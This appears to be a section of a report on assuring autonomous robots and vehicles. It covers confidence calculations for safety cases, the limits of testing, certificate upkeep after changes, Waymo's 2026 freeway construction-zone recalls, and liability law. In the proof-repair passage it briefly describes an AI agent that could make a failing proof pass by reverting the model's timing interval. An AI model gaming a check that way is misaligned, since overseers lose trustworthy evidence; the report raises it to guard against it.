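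Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew them for general use because the result always sinks towards the top of the case and hardly depends on the argument. A developer who divides a claim into more detailed parts may get a lower number for doing better work. They now choose the calculation according to the role the smaller claims play. With three claims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results differ widely:

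| Role of the three claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All required, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All required, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the possible problems (50, 30 and 20 per cent) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each is an independent way to establish the same thing | Multiply the doubts, subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

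In the third row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second claim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the last claim if the first two are true, so it is right to multiply them. One of their examples is a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week, which requires people to detect an attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. The confidences for these steps are 48, 81 and 56 per cent, so the confidence in the whole plan is about 22 per cent.

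If the robot's ten claims each concern a different hazard of equal weight, the weighted average is 0.99, which measures how much of the total concern the case has dealt with. The probability that all ten countermeasures work still lies between 0.90 and 0.99, and an official who reads the average as that probability will be too confident.

The last row can also produce an odd result. Bloomfield and Rushby take a claim that testing supports with 95 per cent confidence and static analysis with 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are independent. If that is 90 per cent, the result is just under 90 per cent, which is less than testing gave by itself. Adding an analysis doesn't weaken the tests, so 95 per cent is still justified even if the methods are not independent,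 and reviewers should treat the higher single figure as the minimum.

### Graydon and Holloway's objection

In 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one example, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety falls only from about 90 to 86 per cent.

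Averages also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence. In a case with twenty claims, one very weak claim barely affects the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the case sound. Nobody could accept a claim as true with only 0.01 per cent confidence in it, so the calculation would never begin. They also multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, so the result depends on confidence in the hazard list. If confidence is 85 per cent in the list and 90 per cent in the other claims, confidence in the safety claim is 76.5 per cent. They consider the splitting example contrived, because a smaller part of a test campaign deserves less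 confidence than the whole. Fixed weights would also prevent the distortion. If the ten parts together kept the original half of the weight, the average would stay at 72.5 per cent.

This answer deals with the extreme examples, but moderate ones remain. Suppose reviewers accept twenty claims as true, with 99 per cent confidence in nineteen and 70 per cent in the other. The equal-weight average is 97.6 per cent, and an official who sees only this figure won't learn about the weak claim. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100 per cent gives 51 per cent, which is low enough to prompt a search for the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the old calculations as a sign of where to investigate.

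Some critics also object that a number suggests more precision than anyone has. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about seals at low temperatures, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. In surveys, practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for numbers. The calculations are most useful for comparing two versions of a case or finding where extra evidence would help, because the same guesses then appear on both sides.

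### From confidence to risk

A high confidence can accompany a high risk. Suppose reviewers are 99 per cent confident that the robot's emergency stop fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. A demand is an occasion when the robot needs the stop. If the reviewers are wrong, they assume the worst, which is that it always fails. The expected probability of failure is then:

```
0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101
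```

The result is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Improving the stop to 1 failure in a million would barely change it. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent would reduce the result to about 2 in 10,000, but few people could justify that much confidence.

Limiting the damage if the claim is wrong is often easier. Assuming certain failure is very pessimistic for a device that has already worked in thousands of trials. If the reviewers can show by other means that the stop fails at most once in 100 demands even when the main argument is mistaken, the expected value is also about 0.0002, with confidence still at 99 per cent.

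### What testing alone can show

Testing gives a failure rate directly, without an argument about design, but very low rates take too long to demonstrate. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a rate of about one failure per billion hours.

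If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, testers need enough hours to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

```
t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours
```

One machine would need to run for about 342,000 years without a failure, or a thousand machines for 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a weaker standard. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50 per cent if nothing else is known, so even meeting this standard would take about a billion hours.

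The same formula applies to a delivery robot. If all 25 robots in a Washington permit worked ten hours a day for three months without a serious failure, they would complete about 22,500 hours. That would support, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below one serious failure per 7,500 hours. At that limit, the fleet would have one serious failure a month. A trial without failures is reassuring, but on its own it doesn't rule out a failure rate that nobody would want to approve.

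Aviation achieves its low failure rates because assessors already have reasons to trust the software before they count any failure-free hours. If they are 95 per cent confident that it contains no critical faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. They also don't need confidence in the aircraft's whole lifetime at the start, because a few aircraft fly for a few months first and their record supports the next, longer period. About 10,000 hours of tests might therefore be enough to begin. A proof can contribute to the initial 95 per cent confidence, but only for the faults it covers.

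### A second channel that may be perfect

Some systems have two channels, either of which can put the machine into a safe state. Engineers can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because a single cause, such as heavy rain, may make both channels fail.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply when one channel is "possibly perfect". Channel A is conventional software, which presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may never fail at all. Assessors estimate the probability that B is not perfect, instead of how often it fails. If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the probability that B is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the whole system fails on a demand is at most:

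```
10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷
```

The two figures can be multiplied because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once those figures are known, A's failure on a demand has no bearing on whether B is perfect. The calculation then assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the true figure can't be higher than the product.

A robot's planner and its verified emergency stop resemble these two channels, but several conditions have to hold before anyone may use the product:

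- Stopping has to be safe, which it isn't halfway across a road.
- Perfect means that B never fails in use. A proof against a mistaken specification doesn't make it perfect.
- The channels can't rely on the same sensor or brakes, because a fault there would defeat both.
- Somebody has to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000. It is a judgement about a single design, and no test can measure it directly.

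Even then, assessors don't know the two figures exactly, and their beliefs about one may depend on their beliefs about the other. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this as the remaining problem. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that both teams worked from the same faulty hazard analysis. If they did, B is imperfect and A fails on 1 demand in 100. If they didn't, B is perfect and A fails on 1 in 10,000. The two figures still average about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the shared mistake alone allows a failure probability of up to 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the product of those averages.

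*Conservative bounds for the pfd* partly solves this problem for two-channel systems. It starts from a deliberately cautious estimate and improves it as the system handles demands without failing. For the robot, the proof of the emergency stop can therefore justify a limited first trial, and the record of that trial can then support a stronger claim.

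## Keeping an approval valid and answering for it

The record of a trial is evidence about the version of the robot that was tested. If the developer updates the software or fits new brakes halfway through, some of the record and some of the proofs may no longer apply. Someone has to work out what still applies before the robots go out again.

### What to store with each certificate

A certificate is about one particular program, so the developer has to record which one. A cryptographic hash does this. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The record for the delivery robot's stopping proof might look like this:

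```
CLAIM          the robot never touches a pedestrian while moving
PROGRAM        hash of the compiled software; compiler version
CONFIGURATION  hash of the settings file; brake and sensor types
STATEMENT      hash of the specification and the model
CHECKER        version; axioms it accepted
ASSUMPTIONS
  brakes reach 2 m/s²           monthly test; monitor at every stop
  response within 0.3 s         monitor at every command
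  pedestrians below 1.5 m/s     street survey every season
  loaded weight up to 40 kg     scale at the depot
APPROVED BY    name; date; date of the next review
```

The settings file needs its own hash because a system that reads its top speed from that file can go faster without any change to its program.

Each assumption has a corresponding check. Monitors on the robot can run some of these checks, as in ModelPlex, but a robot can't weigh itself or survey a street. If a check fails, the certificate lapses, and the robots slow down or stay at the depot until the person named in the record decides what to do. UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval, but a manufacturer can link an incident to a proof only if it has listed the proof's assumptions.

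### Which changes void which proofs

A program can compare the hashes and list every certificate whose inputs have changed, but people still have to decide what to do about changes that don't appear in any file.

| Change | What the developer has to redo | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler version | Evidence that the machine code matches the source | Proofs about the source code |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Error statistics, and any proof about the network | The limiter's proof and the kernel's |
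| Higher top speed in the settings file | The specification and the stopping distance | The kernel's proof |
| Larger cargo box | Brake tests and the stopping distance | Proofs about the software alone |
| New district | Hazard analysis and the street survey | Proofs whose assumptions also hold there |

The cargo box is the easiest to miss. If it raises the loaded weight from 40 to 50 kilograms and the brakes deliver the same force as before, deceleration falls to 1.6 metres per second squared, the same as on wet leaves. The robot then needs the longer gap of about 4.2 metres, even though all the software hashes still match.

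### Rerunning and repairing a proof

After the software changes, the developer first reruns the old proof. Suppose an update to the robot that drives towards a wall makes its computer check the distance every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.1. The proof then fails at the step showing that each round preserves the invariant, v² ≤ 4·d.

A solver can produce a counterexample in which the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, 1.2 metres from the wall, and the program lets it keep its speed. After 0.2 seconds the robot is 0.8 metres away, but it needs 1 metre to stop. The developer replaces 0.1 with 0.2 in the program's test, so that at this speed the robot may keep going only while the wall is at least 1.4 metres away, and the proof succeeds again.

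This failure exposed a real danger. Often, though, the program is fine and only the proof needs repair, for example because the proof refers to a function that the developer has split in two. AI agents can do much of this repair. But an agent could also make the proof succeed here by changing the interval in the model back to 0.1 seconds, so the checker has to compare the model with the stored version each time.

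Developers can reduce the number of proofs they must redo after a change by giving each function a contract, such as the preconditions and postconditions in SPARK. Proofs about the rest of the program rely only on the contract, so if developers change the code inside the speed limiter, only the limiter needs a new proof. If its guarantee changes from 2 to 3 metres per second, they must also redo every proof that relied on the old guarantee.

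### A framework tried on a nuclear inspection robot

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep an assurance case up to date from design through operation to later changes. They have built the design stage and tried it on an illustrative scenario in which a wheeled robot visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each.

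A controller called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. When radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it stops the robot, which stays in place until someone retrieves it. In both cases, the wrapper ignores steering and speed commands from the operator.

The team modelled the controllers in RoboChart and used FDR4 to confirm, in a check covering 209 states, that the wrapper never gets stuck and that its inputs fully determine its behaviour. Other requirements concern the order of the four points, the speed after each radiation reading and the end of the mission when the battery runs low. A separate PRISM model adds chance events and gives the probability that the robot completes its route, enters a forbidden zone or runs low on power, as well as the expected number of exposures to high radiation.

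One of the PRISM formulas is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but it only requires that at some point in the mission the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in the slower mode. A wrapper that ignored three warnings and reacted to the fourth would pass. The RoboChart requirement is stricter because it covers the speed command after every reading. But rerunning the PRISM check after each update would not reveal the mistake in the formula.

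The PRISM2GSN plug-in automates part of the upkeep. Whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, the plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds that part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with one goal for each property. It monitors only the property file, so if an engineer changes only the robot's model, the case keeps the old results until someone saves the properties again.

People still did the following by hand:

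- They wrote the models and the requirements.
- They linked the FDR4 results to the assurance case.
- They added the labels that mark which claims need a run-time monitor, which evidence is missing and how much work it would take to replace.

The stages after design exist only as a plan. Monitors would reopen a goal when an assumption failed or when confidence in the goal fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would collect the monitor logs, any incident reports and the differences between the models, then sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Tools would redo the checks that take little effort, and people would handle those that take a lot of effort or are critical.

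The sorting is the difficult part, and the team leaves automating it to future work. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found companies mostly maintain safety cases by hand and tend to overestimate what a change affects. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it makes every update more expensive, which gives developers a reason to delay repairs.

### Robots that check their own limits

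Because an operator can't inspect every robot every hour, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a robot should work out for itself whether it may continue after it or its surroundings have changed. In what they call self-certification, the robot checks whether it is still within the limits under which people certified it, but doesn't issue itself a new approval. If it is outside those limits or about to leave them, it acts to keep the problem from getting worse.

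The robot needs two descriptions for this. A safety model, taken from the safety case, contains the limits and assumptions behind the approval. A self model lists the robot's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator and rely on other sensors. A fault is harder to detect if the sensor reports on time but gives wrong values.

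A delivery robot whose self model includes its wheel size could detect larger wheels in this way, by comparing the distance it calculates from the turns of its wheels with the distance from satellite positioning. With wheels 10 per cent larger, it would travel 110 metres for every 100 it calculated. It could then return slowly to the depot, where a person would decide what to do.

The robot can check only those limits that someone has written down and its sensors can measure. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification usually assumes a fixed set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand, which may not hold for a complex autonomous system. A safety model taken from the safety case has the same gaps.

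### Waymo's return to the freeway

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when the company's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones on a single day. Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

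Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognise the zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back, with eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of these entries caused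 a collision or an injury.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls. The first covered 4,488 vehicles for entering closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

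Waymo's overall safety record was good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeatedly mishandle one uncommon situation.

### What a proof would have needed

The recall report doesn't mention formal proof, so any answer to whether a proof could have prevented these events is an inference from the causes Waymo gave.

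A proof that the car never hits anything would not have helped, because a car can drive between two cones without touching either. The specification would also have needed a rule that the car never enters a closed lane unless every other option leads to a collision, and a speed limit for when it must enter one.

This rule would have addressed one of Waymo's two causes. If the software has recognised the closure, a small monitor can reject any path through the closed lane, whatever priority the planner gives to other hazards. As in the Simplex design, the planner would not need to be proved.

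The same proof would have been correct but useless where the software failed to recognise the closure, because it assumes that the car detects every closed lane early enough. At 65 miles per hour, with a response time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 120 metres to stop. Nobody can prove that a camera network will recognise every construction zone from that distance. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen closures without a miss. The recall report counts the entries but not the closures that the cars handled correctly, so an outsider can't calculate the rate.

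Information from outside the car could replace some of this recognition. Waymo described the Phoenix closures as planned. Engineers could prove that the route planner avoids every closure on a list, and this would have kept the cars out if the list was complete and up to date. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones, but Waymo has published no such proof. A list wouldn't cover a police traffic break, which officers set up within minutes.

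A monitor could handle closures missing from the list by treating a row of cones as a solid wall. Detecting cones is simpler than recognising a construction zone, but it still relies on a learned component. The car also needs somewhere to go when the monitor rejects a path, since stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous.

| Situation | Requirement | Model or assumption | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
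| Recognised closure, other hazard given priority | Enter only to avoid a collision | The car's own label for the lane | Rejects paths through the lane |
| Planned closure that the car doesn't recognise | Avoid listed sections | The list is complete and current | Compares the route with the list |
| Unplanned closure with cones | Treat a row of cones as a wall | The car detects cones 120 metres ahead | Rejects paths between the cones |
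| Police holding back traffic | Stay behind the police vehicles | The car recognises what they are doing | No simple test |

Strict change control might have prevented more of the November entries than any single proof. The April and May events showed that the assumption about recognising closures was false, so a certificate based on it would have lapsed. Improved software would not have restored the certificate without new evidence about recognition. A short trial might not have provided that evidence, since the first entry on the later list came more than three months after the cars returned.

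### Who answers for the decision

When a checker accepts an update, no reviewer has examined it, but people chose to rely on the checker, wrote the specification and supplied the tools. Two recent European laws on the subject give machine-checked proofs no special status.

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot can be certified as meeting its specification and still be defective under this test.

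Several other provisions of the directive affect developers who rely on proofs:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include the certificate and its assumptions. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
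- The maker of a defective component is liable as well. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so a robot maker that uses such a kernel has to answer for its faults.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer that listed "brakes reach 2 m/s²" as an assumption would find it hard to argue that weak brakes were undiscoverable.

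In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The vehicle must drive safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full system. Under a 2018 Act, an injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

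| Party | Example of a mistake | How it would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It assumed stronger brakes than the robot has | To the victim under the directive, or to the insurer and the regulator in Britain |
| Outside author of the specification | The rules leave out closed lanes | To the manufacturer under a contract, or to a victim who can show negligence |
| Tool supplier | The checker accepted a false proof | Under its contract; as a component maker if the faulty tool is a monitor inside the robot |
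| Regulator | It accepted an inadequate specification | To the courts and the legislature; victims can rarely claim damages |

It makes sense for the manufacturer to answer to the victim first, because it controls the product and a pedestrian can't be expected to find out whether the brakes, the specification or the checker was at fault. But compensation alone doesn't correct a bad specification, so the record should also name the person who approved the specification and has the authority to change it.

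### Records that an outsider can check

Someone who wants to know whether a proof concerns the robot on the street has to confirm four things:

1. The certificate proves the published statement. Anyone with the certificate, the statement and the input files can run the checker again.
2. The proof is about the approved program. If it covers the source code, an independent laboratory can compile that code with the recorded tools and compare the resulting file with the approved one. This works only if the developer has set up the process so that the same source always produces an identical file.
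3. The robot runs the approved program. A security chip can sign the hash of the software that the robot loaded when it started, and an inspector can compare this with the record.
4. The machine matches the model. Somebody has to weigh it, measure its wheels and test its brakes.

The manufacturer can keep its source code confidential by showing it only to the laboratory. The hashes should go into a public, append-only log. Otherwise a manufacturer could replace the record after an accident.

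Current recall records contain less than this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) at least identified the affected Waymo cars as those with software older than the 7 November 2024 release. The July 2026 report on the construction zones identifies neither the faulty version nor the corrected one. Waymo installed the correction between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, so an outsider can't tell from the report which version a particular car was running that week.

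### Contesting and withdrawing an approval

An objector doesn't need access to the software to refute an assumption. A charity such as Living Streets could film people hurrying to a station to challenge the pedestrian walking speed assumed in the robot's approval. The authority should have to reply within a fixed time and suspend the certificate if the objection is right. Other objections, such as a mismatch between the installed program and the approved one or a bug in the checker, need technical evidence.

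An authority can withdraw part of an approval. California has barred Waymo's cars from freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, but they may still use ordinary streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), so the burden of proof is on the company rather than the regulator. Britain's 2024 Act also allows the government to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

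Waymo could not solve the problem by going back to the previous software, which is often the quickest response to a bad update, because earlier versions had also entered closed lanes. The company had to shrink the operational design domain instead.

A withdrawal also has to reach the machines. A robot could download a signed permission every morning and stay in the depot without one. If the authority withdraws an approval at noon, even a robot that has lost its connection will stop operating by the next morning. Robots already on the street should return to the depot or wait in a safe place for collection.
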